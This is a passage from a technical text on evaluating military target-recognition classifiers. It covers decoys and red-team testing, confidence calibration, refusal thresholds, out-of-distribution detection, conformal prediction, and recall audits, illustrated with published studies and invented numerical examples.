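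The results of the two experiments are compatible. The patterns worked when the attacker knew the detector, the place and the approximate height, but failed when moved to a new place and scale. Like classifiers, adversarial patterns can suffer from distribution shift. They are therefore most credible as a threat where the opponent controls the ground and can predict the view, as when a drone flies a regular route over an air base.

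The evidence for a threat to satellite imagery is much weaker than Du and colleagues suggest when they call that threat "palpable". Their roof pattern would cover about four by three pixels in a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, too few to preserve its details. Neither team filmed in rain, fog or snow, so claims about bad weather are based on simulation.

These results do not apply to radar, because printed colours on thin paper hardly change a radar echo. Testing a SAR recogniser against deliberate changes requires separate radar trials.

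Hartnett and colleagues also argue that a computed pattern deserves attention only if it works about as well as ordinary camouflage or decoys, which are cheap and familiar, but they did not make that comparison. A tester with a limited budget should start with nets, covers and decoys, since armies already own them.

### Giving the opponent a turn

Decoys should be a separate class in the test set because they are designed to pass for tanks, while the bulldozers and lorries in the T-72 claim resemble tanks only by accident. Suppose a test contains 950 non-targets, of which 20 are decoys. A classifier that accepts all 20 decoys as tanks and rejects the other 930 non-targets has a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. Reporting the decoy results separately would show that it mistook every decoy for a tank.

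The tester should keep at least one make of decoy out of the training data. Otherwise the test may not reveal that the classifier has only learned to recognise one manufacturer's product. The tester should also report how many real tanks the classifier rejected as decoys, because if it rejects tanks too readily, an opponent can protect real ones by making them look fake.

The tester also needs a red team, a group that plays the opponent, because fixed test images don't change in response to the classifier's output. The team disguises a vehicle, sees the label and score, and tries again. This test is deliberately severe, since real opponents seldom see scores. In a milder version, the team learns only which vehicles would have been attacked. The two results should be reported separately because the team has different information in each test.

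Before the test, the tester should set limits on days, materials and attempts, and require that the vehicle can still do its job. Burying a tank in earth, for example, makes it hard to recognise but also largely unusable. The number of attempts matters as well as the final miss rate, since a classifier that fails on the third attempt is easier to defeat than one that first fails on the thirtieth.

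Picking the most successful of 20 disguises exaggerates its effect, just as picking the best of 20 networks exaggerates its accuracy, so the red team should test that disguise again on new images. When the developer retrains the classifier, the red team tests it again and may change its methods, because reusing the old disguises would show only whether the classifier now handles those disguises.

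Testers should keep results on images involving deception separate from results on ordinary images, because a combined score depends on the share of images that involve deception, which the opponent chooses and the tester cannot know. For example, if a hypothetical system had an error rate of 5 percent on ordinary images and 60 percent on those involving deception, its overall error rate would be about 8 percent if one image in 20 involved deception and 32.5 percent if half did.

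To find out what caused a loss in recognition, the tester can photograph the same vehicle bare, under the disguise, and under a plain cover of the same size, all from the same angles on the same day. The difference in recognition between the disguised and plainly covered vehicle is the part of the loss that comes from the disguise's design rather than from hiding some of the vehicle.

### Checking with a different kind of sensor

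A recognition system that mistakes a wooden tank for a real one in one photograph is likely to make the same mistake in a second. A thermal camera or radar measures other properties. The wooden tank has no engine to warm it, and wood and plastic return weaker radar echoes than steel plates and corners. The thermal check fails if the real tanks have also stood cold all night, and a more expensive decoy may imitate heat or radar echoes. Testers should therefore use the best decoys available to measure how much a second sensor helps.

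Suppose, again with invented figures, that decoys deceive the camera's classifier 80 percent of the time and the radar's 30 percent. If the errors are unrelated, 24 percent of decoys will deceive both. If every decoy that deceives the radar's classifier also deceives the camera's, the figure is 30 percent. Either is far better than the camera's 80 percent, but requiring the two classifiers to agree also means missing more real tanks. If each independently recognises 80 percent of real tanks, both will recognise only 64 percent.

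A disagreement between the sensors is therefore a reason to send the object to an analyst rather than delete it. The analyst needs to see each sensor's result and the time of each image. If the radar image was taken an hour after the camera image, a real tank has had time to drive away, so empty ground in the radar image is no evidence that the tank was a decoy.

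## Reading the classifier's confidence and its refusals

When only one sensor has seen an object, the analyst has no second result to compare and often has to rely on the number beside the label, as in "tank, 0.91". This can be read as a 91 percent chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked the software's scores against correct answers from similar conditions and found that they match how often its labels are right.

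### Where the number comes from

For each chip, the last layer of a neural network produces one raw score, or logit, for every type in the library. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for type $i$, and $K$ is the number of types. The confidence shown beside the label is usually the largest $p_i$.

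In an invented example, a library holds only the T-72, the T-62 and the BMP-2, and a chip gets logits of 6, 3 and 2 for them. Softmax turns these into about 94, 5 and 2 percent. An excavator, which is not in the library, then gets logits of −1, −4 and −5. Each is seven lower than before, which divides the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same amount, so the classifier also labels the excavator a T-72, with about 94 percent confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so it discards their overall level, which might have indicated that the object resembled nothing in the library.

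The confidences must add up to one over the known types, so none can be assigned to "none of these". With three types, the highest confidence can't fall below 33 percent, whatever the image shows. It is often much higher, because the network has learned only what separates its own types from one another, and an excavator may fall well to the T-72's side of every boundary. Similarly, in Shaya's partial-library experiment, the network mostly mistook vehicles of known types for other types when they were seen from an unfamiliar angle.

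A developer can add a class called "other", but has to supply examples for it, and the next unfamiliar object may look like none of them. Some detectors score each type separately, so the scores need not add up to one, but an unfamiliar object can still score high for one type.

### Comparing confidence with correct answers

A classifier is calibrated if its labels are right as often as its confidence suggests. For example, about 90 percent of the labels with a confidence of about 0.9 should be right. To check this, a tester sorts labelled test images into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct labels. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 images.

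| Confidence band | Images | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 300 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Above 0.95 | 400 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert A_b - C_b \rvert$$

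Here $n_b$ is the number of images in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of images, $A_b$ is the share of correct labels in the band and $C_b$ is the average confidence. For the table, it comes to 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The top band matters most to an analyst, who would expect two errors per 100 labels there but would find 15.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that gives every label a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which labels to check. Each confidence band also combines vehicle types, so underconfidence on lorries can cancel overconfidence on T-62s.

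*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that LeNet, a small early network, was well calibrated, whereas modern networks tended to be overconfident. Part of the reason is how networks are trained. The usual training penalty for an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct type. This penalty keeps shrinking as $p$ approaches one, so training keeps raising confidence long after the network labels every training image correctly.

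### Repairing confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling, the usual repair, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before softmax. With $T=2$, the logits 6, 3 and 2 become 3, 1.5 and 1, and the confidence in "T-72" falls from 94 to 74 percent. The order of the types stays the same, so no label changes. The developer picks the $T$ that makes the confidences best fit the labels on images the network did not train on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that this simple method was often the most effective of those it compared.

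Those labelled images have to come from the conditions of use, because $T$ corrects only the overconfidence found in them. If a network is right 90 percent of the time on summer images and 40 percent on snow images, a $T$ fitted to the summer images will leave it far too confident on snow. Calibration also gets worse when the proportions of vehicle types change, even if each type looks the same as before, but a tester who knows the new proportions can correct for this.

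The 2025 study *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* used 3,671 MSTAR images, the same number as in the standard training set taken at 17 degrees. Its results therefore probably describe conditions similar to those in training. Even under those conditions, two established calibration methods other than temperature scaling did little to improve the network's raw confidence and sometimes made it worse.

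Labelled images from the field are necessary but may not be enough. *Operational Calibration* (2019) applied temperature scaling to networks in new conditions, using labelled data from those conditions, and found that it hardly helped. In one task it reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.196 to 0.138, but did so by moving every confidence close to 0.5. A measure of how well the confidence separated right labels from wrong ones fell from 0.014 to zero. Temperature scaling divides all the network's outputs by the same number, so it can't single out the wrong labels. The study got better results with a method that learned its corrections from the network's internal features, which can treat two images differently even when their confidence is the same.

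### The Air Force's missile recogniser

The best-known military case of misplaced confidence is an experimental target recognition program described in a talk by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Patrick Tucker reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021). The program had done well under perfect conditions. Its first data came from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down and searched for several missiles.

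Simpson said the program was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the program can tell which change caused the poor result. The experiments on ATRNet-STAR make the angle a likely cause, but the article doesn't say whether either sensor was a radar. It also omits the name of the system, the number of images, the score under the original conditions and the meaning of "accurate", which might refer to missed missiles, false detections or wrong types. The 90 percent could be the average confidence on the new images, or something less exact. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the case occurred "in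 real conditions", but Tucker describes a test.

The case is therefore good evidence that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but poor evidence of how often that happens. If 90 percent was the average confidence, the ECE was at least 65 points, since the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the gap between their averages. A higher temperature could have lowered the average confidence to 25 percent, matching the program's accuracy, but the program would not have recognised any more missiles.

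### Refusing to label below a threshold

Software can also withhold a label when its confidence is low. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, Padmanaban and Feng (2026) studied this with vehicles overtaking cyclists. Their network sorts vehicles into six body types and returns "unknown" if its confidence is below 0.60. They tested it on a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and then, without retraining or changing the threshold, on video from an instrumented bicycle elsewhere. The counts below come from their results.

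| Vehicles | Outcome | Ann Arbor | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Right | 3,571 (93.9%) | 276 (88.7%) |
| All | Refused | 118 (3.1%) | 18 (5.8%) |
| All | Wrong | 116 (3.0%) | 17 (5.5%) |
| Minivans | Right | 115 (91.3%) | 9 (56.3%) |
| Minivans | Refused | 3 (2.4%) | 4 (25.0%) |
| Minivans | Wrong | 8 (6.3%) | 3 (18.8%) |

The network had trouble with minivans at the new sites, and its refusal rate for them rose from 2.4 to 25 percent. That rise is unlikely to be chance, even with only 16 minivans. A user who didn't have the correct answers but saw more vehicles labeled "unknown" would have had good reason to investigate.

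The share of minivans labelled correctly fell by 35 points. Refusals account for about 23 of those points and wrong labels for 12, although Padmanaban and Feng attribute the fall almost entirely to refusals. The rise in wrong labels is based on three vehicles and might be chance, but it is not evidence that refusals caught the errors. Across all types, the classifier mislabelled about as many vehicles as it refused to label.

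The test was also fairly easy. Both sets show ordinary vehicles from the roadside, and the count leaves out buses, motorcycles and anything else outside the six types. Of the training images, 1,918 came from footage of the same Ann Arbor street, so the network may have been trained on some of the vehicles in the test. That would lower the baseline refusal rate used for comparison with the new sites.

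The same threshold would have done little for the missile recogniser. If its average confidence was 90 percent, at most a quarter of its labels can have been below 0.60, because any more would have pulled the average under 90 percent. At least 75 labels in every 100 would therefore have passed. Only 25 in every 100 were right, so even if every refused label had been wrong, at most a third of the accepted labels would have been correct. A threshold works when unfamiliar images lower the confidence, as the minivans did, and users cannot tell from the confidence alone whether that will happen.

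### Measuring distance from the training data

Another approach is to ignore the confidence and check whether the image resembles anything from training. Before computing the logits, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called internal features, and images that it treats alike get similar lists. The software can measure the distance from a new image's list to the nearest list in a reference set and decline to label the image if the distance is too large.

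*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on radar images. The team, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated SAMPLE images of ten vehicle types with heavy random noise added. They set the distance threshold to flag about 1 percent of such images as unfamiliar. The table gives the range over four networks, in percent.

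| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3 to 1.6 | 94 to 96 |
| Simulated, without noise | 48 to 92 | 91 to 99 |
| Measured MSTAR, similar depression angles | 16 to 32 | 69 to 87 |
| Measured MSTAR, about 30 degrees | 82 to 96 | 26 to 81 |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100 | – |

The networks labelled the simulated images without noise very well, but the distance rule flagged about half of them or more. With one network it would have refused 891 of 1,345 images, 98 percent of which had the right label. The rule flagged the measured images much less often, though the networks labelled them much less accurately. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of check can't replace measuring accuracy.

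Distance does give some indication of which labels are wrong. Among the measured images at similar angles, one network was right on 76 percent of those it accepted and 52 percent of those it flagged. Refusing the flagged images would have removed 30 percent of the images and 47 percent of the errors. The flags could help an analyst decide which labels to check first, but they would miss more than half of the errors.

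The results at 30 degrees are based on 114 images of two vehicle types, and accuracy there ranged from about 11 to 96 percent across the 50 networks the team trained. The perfect score on photographs and noise is not very reassuring either, because analysts can already tell household objects from tanks. The test did not include the most important case, a vehicle of an unknown type.

### Detecting objects outside the library

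To catch unknown vehicles, a developer can build a separate detector. One common design records the region where each known type's internal features usually fall, and rejects an object that falls outside all of these regions. Another trains many networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the object may be unknown. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, combined many networks trained on simulated radar images for this purpose, because nobody can list in advance every target a live scene might contain.

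The threshold is also hard to set without knowing which new types will appear. According to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), the best boundary between known and unknown classes varies significantly with the number and type of unknown classes. A threshold that separates ten known vehicle types from one new truck becomes less accurate as more new types appear, and can eventually stop filtering them out.

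Published results can hide this problem when testers choose the threshold after the test. A common measure is the share of unknown objects accepted when the threshold is set to accept 90 percent of the known ones. Finding that threshold requires the scores of known objects in the test itself, which a crew in the field doesn't have. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a study of identifying radio transmitters, reports this measure separately from the result with a threshold fixed beforehand.

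Resetting the threshold for a new radar can change the results greatly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fixed threshold accepts 90 percent of known vehicles on the old radar. On a new radar all the scores drop, and the same threshold accepts 60 percent of known vehicles and 10 percent of unknown ones. If a tester lowers the threshold until it again accepts 90 percent of known vehicles, it may also accept 35 percent of unknown ones. The crew will get the 60 and 10 percent rates, because its threshold was fixed before it left. A buyer should ask for those two rates, measured on vehicle types that weren't used to set the threshold.

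Refusal methods don't help with objects that the software never detected. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) point out in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that a classifier can't recover objects for which the earlier stage proposed no box. If the pre-screener drops a tank, the classifier never gives it a label or a confidence score, and never refuses it either.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

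Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of types and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. The developer sets aside $n$ labelled images that were not used in training and gives each a score that is higher when the network does worse, such as one minus the probability it gave the correct type. For a guarantee of 90 percent, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up to a whole number, as the threshold. For a new image, the software scores each type as if it were the correct one and lists every type that scores at or below the threshold.

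With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every type with a probability of at least 15 percent. For a chip that the classifier scores at 55 percent for the T-72, 35 percent for the T-62 and 10 percent for the BMP-2, the list is "T-72 or T-62". This is more useful than a bare refusal because the analyst learns that the object is probably a tank of uncertain type.

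The guarantee holds even if the network is poor or badly calibrated, although a poor network produces long lists. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its score for the correct type is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images together with the new one would not change the probabilities.

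Exchangeability fails when the new images come from a different season, angle or radar. The new scores then tend to be higher than the old ones, and the list omits the correct type more often than the guarantee allows. The guarantee doesn't hold at all for an object outside the library, since its type can't appear on any list.

A change in the mix of vehicles can be enough to break the guarantee. Suppose that 90 percent of the calibration images show lorries and 10 percent show tanks, and that the classifier's lists contain the right type for 94 percent of the lorries but only 54 percent of the tanks. The average is the guaranteed 90 percent. If a new area has equal numbers of lorries and tanks, the average drops to 74 percent, even though no vehicle looks any different. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar medical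 images but failed when either the images or the mix of classes changed.

Giving each type of vehicle or aircraft its own threshold protects against a change in the mix of types, as long as the images of each type still look the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that when the images also change, someone has to measure how often the classifier's lists of possible types include the right one, or justify the expected rate with a further assumption.

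In an unfinished study, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how many false alarms result from restoring such a guarantee for a road camera. They used a related method to choose the confidence threshold of a standard object detector so that it would miss no more than 20 percent of objects on average. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Setting new thresholds on labelled night images brought the misses back within 20 percent, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No threshold could have guaranteed a miss rate much below 20 percent, because the detector failed to find 11 to 18 percent of the objects at any confidence. Road photographs differ from military imagery, but the trade-off is general. When a detector gets worse, keeping one kind of error within the guaranteed limit leads to more of the other kind.

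Some repairs need no labelled images from the new conditions, but they rely on assumptions about what has changed. One gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. According to *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025), it assumes that the developer knows how much more common each kind of image has become. Another, from *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026), uses the network's own guesses as stand-in labels and assumes a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed. On standard sets of images of digits and everyday objects, it reduced the loss of coverage but produced longer lists. Neither assumption is easy to check for vehicles that an opponent is hiding.

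### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

In military use, the correct answers become known late, if at all, so a way to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images would be very valuable. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods of doing this for radar detectors, which decide whether an echo contains a target.

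The simplest way to estimate accuracy on new data is to average the network's confidence on that data. This works only if the network is still calibrated there. If the missile recogniser's average confidence was 90 percent, this method would have estimated its accuracy at 90 percent.

A more careful method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. For a classifier that is wrong on 10 percent of them, the threshold might be 0.70. If 25 percent of the new images fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 25 percent. The method still works if the network is overconfident by a constant amount, but it assumes that the link between low confidence and error is the same in the new images as in the test images. In one test on heart images with artificial changes, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of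 Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that the plain average missed the true figure by 15.1 points and the threshold method by 3.2. A new sensor may disturb the link between confidence and error more than artificial changes do.

A developer can also estimate the error rate by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree. This count misses images on which both networks give the same wrong answer. If each is wrong on 30 percent of images, and they give the same wrong answer on 20 percent, they disagree on only 20 percent, so the estimate is ten points too low. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to share many errors, for instance if both learned to recognise the same patch of ground.

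Zang and colleagues find that averaging the network's confidence tends to overestimate its performance when conditions change, because the average does not reflect whether the network is assigning too many objects to one class. Their method compares the proportions of classes the network assigns in the new data with those in the training data, and estimates a higher error when the mismatch is bigger. It beat the older methods on a public set of measured radar data.

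For a search task this assumption is risky, because the share of targets can differ greatly between training and use. Suppose half the training images show tanks, but only 5 percent of the objects in a new area are tanks. A perfect classifier would label 5 percent of the objects as tanks, and the method would count the 45-point difference as errors. The method could also miss real errors, because a classifier that mistakes as many tanks for lorries as lorries for tanks still gets the totals right.

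Every such method needs some assumption, because the same outputs can occur with very different accuracies. Suppose software flags 100 objects as tanks with high confidence in each of two valleys. In the first valley they are tanks, and in the second they are decoys good enough to produce the same images. The chips, confidences and distances from the training data are identical, but every label is right in the first valley and wrong in the second.

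Checking a small sample of a classifier's labels against the true answers can settle questions about its accuracy that no amount of unlabelled data can. If somebody had checked 40 of the missile recogniser's labels, chosen at random from the new sensor's images, and found ten of them right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would have run from about 13 to 41 percent. That interval is wide, but it easily rules out an accuracy of 90 percent.

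## Managing the review queue when targets are rare

Analysts can check only so many flags in a shift, and when targets are rare, most of those flags are false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search produces 100,000 chips, of which 100 show real targets. The classifier's recall is 90 percent and its false alarm rate is 1 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a flag is real. It is simplest in terms of odds:

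$$\frac{P(\text{target}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Before the classifier runs, the odds that a chip shows a target are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.01, or 90, making them 90 to 999, so only 8.3 percent of flags are correct. In a test set with equal numbers of targets and other objects, the starting odds would be 1 to 1, and 98.9 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

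If a change of season lowers recall to 60 percent and raises the false alarm rate to 3 percent, a flag multiplies the odds that a target is present by only 20.

| | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False flags | 999 | 2,997 |
| All flags | 1,089 | 3,057 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Targets seen in 1,000 flags taken at random | 83 | 20 |

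Recall has fallen by a third, but analysts who can review 1,000 flags now see about three-quarters fewer targets, mostly because of the extra false alarms. They would have seen 57 targets if only recall had changed, and 29 if only the false alarm rate had changed. If another 100,000 chips arrive every day, the backlog grows by 89 flags a day before the change and by 2,057 a day after it.

### Fitting the threshold to the analysts' time

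Raising the score threshold reduces the number of flags but also lowers recall. The table continues the invented example under the new conditions. Analysts still review up to 1,000 flags, chosen at random when there are more.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Flags | Targets the analysts see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 3% | 3,057 | 20 |
| Higher | 50% | 1.5% | 1,549 | 32 |
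| Higher still | 42% | 0.95% | 991 | 42 |
| Highest | 25% | 0.3% | 325 | 25 |

The third threshold has lower recall than the original one, yet the analysts see twice as many targets because they can review every flag. Raising the threshold further only leaves them with spare time. The best threshold therefore changes with the number of analysts as well as with the classifier.

Ranking the flags by score and reviewing the highest first finds about the same 42 targets at any threshold low enough to fill the queue. This works even with uncalibrated scores, as long as real targets tend to score higher than false ones. But a ranked queue always postpones the same kinds of target. If tanks under nets consistently score low, no analyst will ever see one. To find out what the ranking misses, a supervisor can reserve 100 of the 1,000 reviews for flags drawn at random from the rest of the queue. In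 the example, this loses two or three targets from the end of the ranked list and gains about one from the random draw, so the net loss is small.

Recall can change even when the detection threshold stays the same. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* describes a worldwide search for ships in images from two European radar satellites. The software flags cells much brighter than the sea around them. The statistics of the images drifted over the years, so the researchers set separate thresholds for five periods to keep detecting about 60 percent of vessels 15 to 20 metres long. For one of the satellites, the threshold rose from 14 to 22 standard deviations above the background. The researchers could make these adjustments because many ships broadcast their positions, so they could check which ones the software had missed.

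### Correcting a score for a different base rate

A classifier's confidence reflects how common each type was in training. Suppose that half of the training chips showed tanks, and that the classifier is calibrated on that mix. If tanks are much rarer in use, the software or the analyst can correct the score:

$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{odds from the score}\times\frac{\text{odds of a tank in use}}{\text{odds of a tank in training}}$$

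The label "tank, 0.91" corresponds to odds of 0.91 to 0.09, or about 10 to 1. With one tank per 1,000 chips, the corrected odds are 10 to 999, so the object has about a 1 percent chance of being a tank. Even a score of 0.999 means only a 50 percent chance. If the library has several types, the software multiplies each type's probability by its share in use, divides by its share in training, then rescales the results to sum to one.

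Within one area, this correction leaves the order of the queue unchanged, but it can reorder flags from different areas. Suppose one object in 50 near a barracks is a tank, but only one in 1,000 in open country. A score of 0.95 near the barracks then corresponds to a 28 percent chance that the object is a tank, and a score of 0.99 in open country to only 9 percent. This is a reason to review the flag near the barracks first. The exception is when the classifier has already used the barracks as evidence, because the correction then counts that evidence twice.

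The correction assumes that each type looks the same in use as it did in training, and it needs an estimate of the new base rate, which may be little more than a guess. The ship researchers tested how much this guess mattered when they sorted vessels into fishing boats and others. The software classed 77 percent of the untracked vessels as fishing boats when they assumed that two-thirds of vessels were fishing boats, and 63 percent when they assumed one-third. They reported both figures, which is better than choosing one.

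### What the unflagged chips can hide

Reviewing flags gives a good estimate of precision but none of recall, because nobody reviews the chips that contain the missed targets. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the same problem for auditors of social media platforms. Precision is statistically simple to estimate, but estimating recall means searching everything the software did not flag, where violations may be as rare as one in 1,000.

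In the invented search before the season changed, the classifier left 98,911 chips unflagged, ten of which showed targets. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of the unflagged chips at random and finds no targets. When an auditor finds no targets in $n$ randomly chosen chips, the upper bound on the target rate is about $3/n$, so up to 0.3 percent of the unflagged chips, or about 297, could still be missed targets. The chips it flagged included 90 targets, so the classifier's recall could be as low as 90 out of 387, or 23 percent.

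The audit also hardly distinguishes a good system from a poor one. A sample of 1,000 would contain no missed targets about 90 percent of the time before the season changed, and about 66 percent of the time afterwards, when the classifier misses 40 targets.

To show that recall is at least 80 percent, the auditor would have to check about 13,000 unflagged chips without finding a target. A system with a true recall of 90 percent would pass that audit only about a quarter of the time.

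*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which concerns document searches, estimates recall by sampling both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents, and warns that the estimate is biased. In the invented search, the auditor finds no misses nine times in ten and estimates recall at 100 percent. In most other cases, the auditor finds one miss, counts it as about 99 missed chips, and estimates recall at 48 percent. The average estimate is about 95 percent, although true recall is 90 percent. An audit should therefore report a range as well as a single figure.

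### Three ways to estimate recall with less work

**Weighting the sample by score.** An auditor can sample more chips from just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each chip by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 4,911 of the unflagged chips scored just below the threshold and contain eight of the ten misses. If the auditor takes 800 of the 1,000 sampled chips from this group, the audit will find 1.3 misses on average, compared with 0.1 in a simple random sample.

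The weakness is that only 200 checks remain for the other 94,000 chips. Even if those checks find no misses, that group could contain up to 1,410, so the audit provides almost no information about targets that the classifier rejected with high confidence. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which studies this kind of sampling for rare categories, notes that classifiers for such categories are particularly likely to be poorly calibrated. Weighted sampling is most useful when the scores still separate targets from other objects reasonably well, and a change of conditions can make that separation worse.

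The auditor can plant images of known targets in the stream and count how many the software flags. If it flags 88 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is about 80 to 93 percent, much narrower than the clean audit gave. But the interval applies only to targets like the planted ones. Images pasted into finished chips also bypass the pre-screener and may have telltale edges. Parking real vehicles under the flight path tests the whole chain, though a crew can seldom do this in enemy territory.

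**Using another sensor.** The ship study checked the software's detections against vessels that had broadcast a position within two minutes of a radar image. The software detected more than 95 percent of vessels over 50 metres long and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate dropped steeply for smaller vessels. It was also lower for vessels less than a kilometre apart, because a bright neighbour raises the background level that the detector uses for comparison.

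These figures come from ships that broadcast, but the search mattered mainly for finding ships that did not. If the silent ships are more often small or made of wood, the software will miss more of them. An army has a similar problem when it uses radio intercepts to check image recognition. If intercepts locate 40 vehicles and the software flagged 30 of them, recall appears to be 75 percent. But a crew that hides its tank under a net probably also keeps off the radio, so the intercepts would leave out many of the vehicles the software is most likely to miss, and the true recall would be lower.

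### Searching for Chinese missile sites

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, measured how much time a classifier saves in a large search. The University of Missouri team chose about 94,000 square kilometres of land along China's southeastern coast. Public records listed 14 missile sites there, and the searchers found two more. Three students with an average of 700 hours' experience with satellite images first searched the whole area by eye.

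The team then trained a network on 94 Chinese sites outside the study area. The software cut the satellite images into 19.7 million overlapping chips, flagged 9,278 of them, and grouped neighbouring flags into 2,079 candidate sites. Other people reviewed these candidates one at a time in ranked order.

| Searchers | Sites found, out of 16 | False sites reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experienced students, by eye | 15, 12 and 14 | 0, 2 and 0 | 42 to 77 hours |
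| Four novices, with the software | 15, 15, 11 and 14 | 1, 1, 1 and 0 | 35 to 50 minutes |
| Two experts, with the software | 15 and 15 | 0 and 0 | 27 and 59 minutes |

On average the novices needed 42 minutes. Marcum and colleagues calculated that this was 81 times faster than searching by eye, with about the same accuracy, after adjusting for a small part of the area that the software did not process. This comparison counts only people's time, and the computers also needed about 13 hours to process the images.

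All six people who used the software missed the same site because it never appeared in their queue. The network had detected it with 99.999 percent confidence, but the grouping step discarded it as an isolated detection because no neighbouring chip was flagged. A test of the network alone would have counted this site as a success. The users themselves made the other misses, and one novice rejected four real sites that the software had presented.

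Fewer than 1 percent of the candidates were real, a lower share than in the invented queue after the season changed. The novices could cope with so many false candidates because they spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each. If each candidate had taken a minute, as a doubtful vehicle in a radar image might, the review would have taken 35 hours and saved less than half of the time.

Several other things made the task easy. A missile site can be 250 metres across and often has launch pads in a ring, so it filled much of a chip at a resolution of one metre. A tank would cover only about seven pixels by four at that resolution. The sites don't move, so the team could use archived images and leave out areas that had only coarse images. The training sites were in the same country as the test sites, and the team left out sites too large for a chip. With only 16 test sites, finding 15 is consistent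 with a recall of about 70 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The standard test of the network greatly overestimated the number of flags. At the chosen threshold, the false alarm rate in the test was 1.6 percent, which would have meant about 315,000 flagged chips in the search, but the network flagged 9,278. The training and test data included only 376 original images without a missile site, all taken five kilometres from one. A team planning a search should therefore measure the false alarm rate on a large, typical part of the search area before deciding how many analysts it needs.

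A follow-up, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), searched the same area but added detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. The added detectors used images with half-metre resolution. Combining detections of the whole site and its parts gives the software more evidence for deciding which candidates an analyst should review.

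### Searching the sea and watching for construction

The worldwide ship search is newer and far larger, covering 753,030 radar images taken between 2016 and 2022. The researchers could not check that many images by eye, so they estimated false alarms using imagery of 150 million square kilometres of water where few ships should have been present. The software made 5.4 detections per 10,000 square kilometres there. Even if all of these were false, they would be only about 2 percent of all detections.

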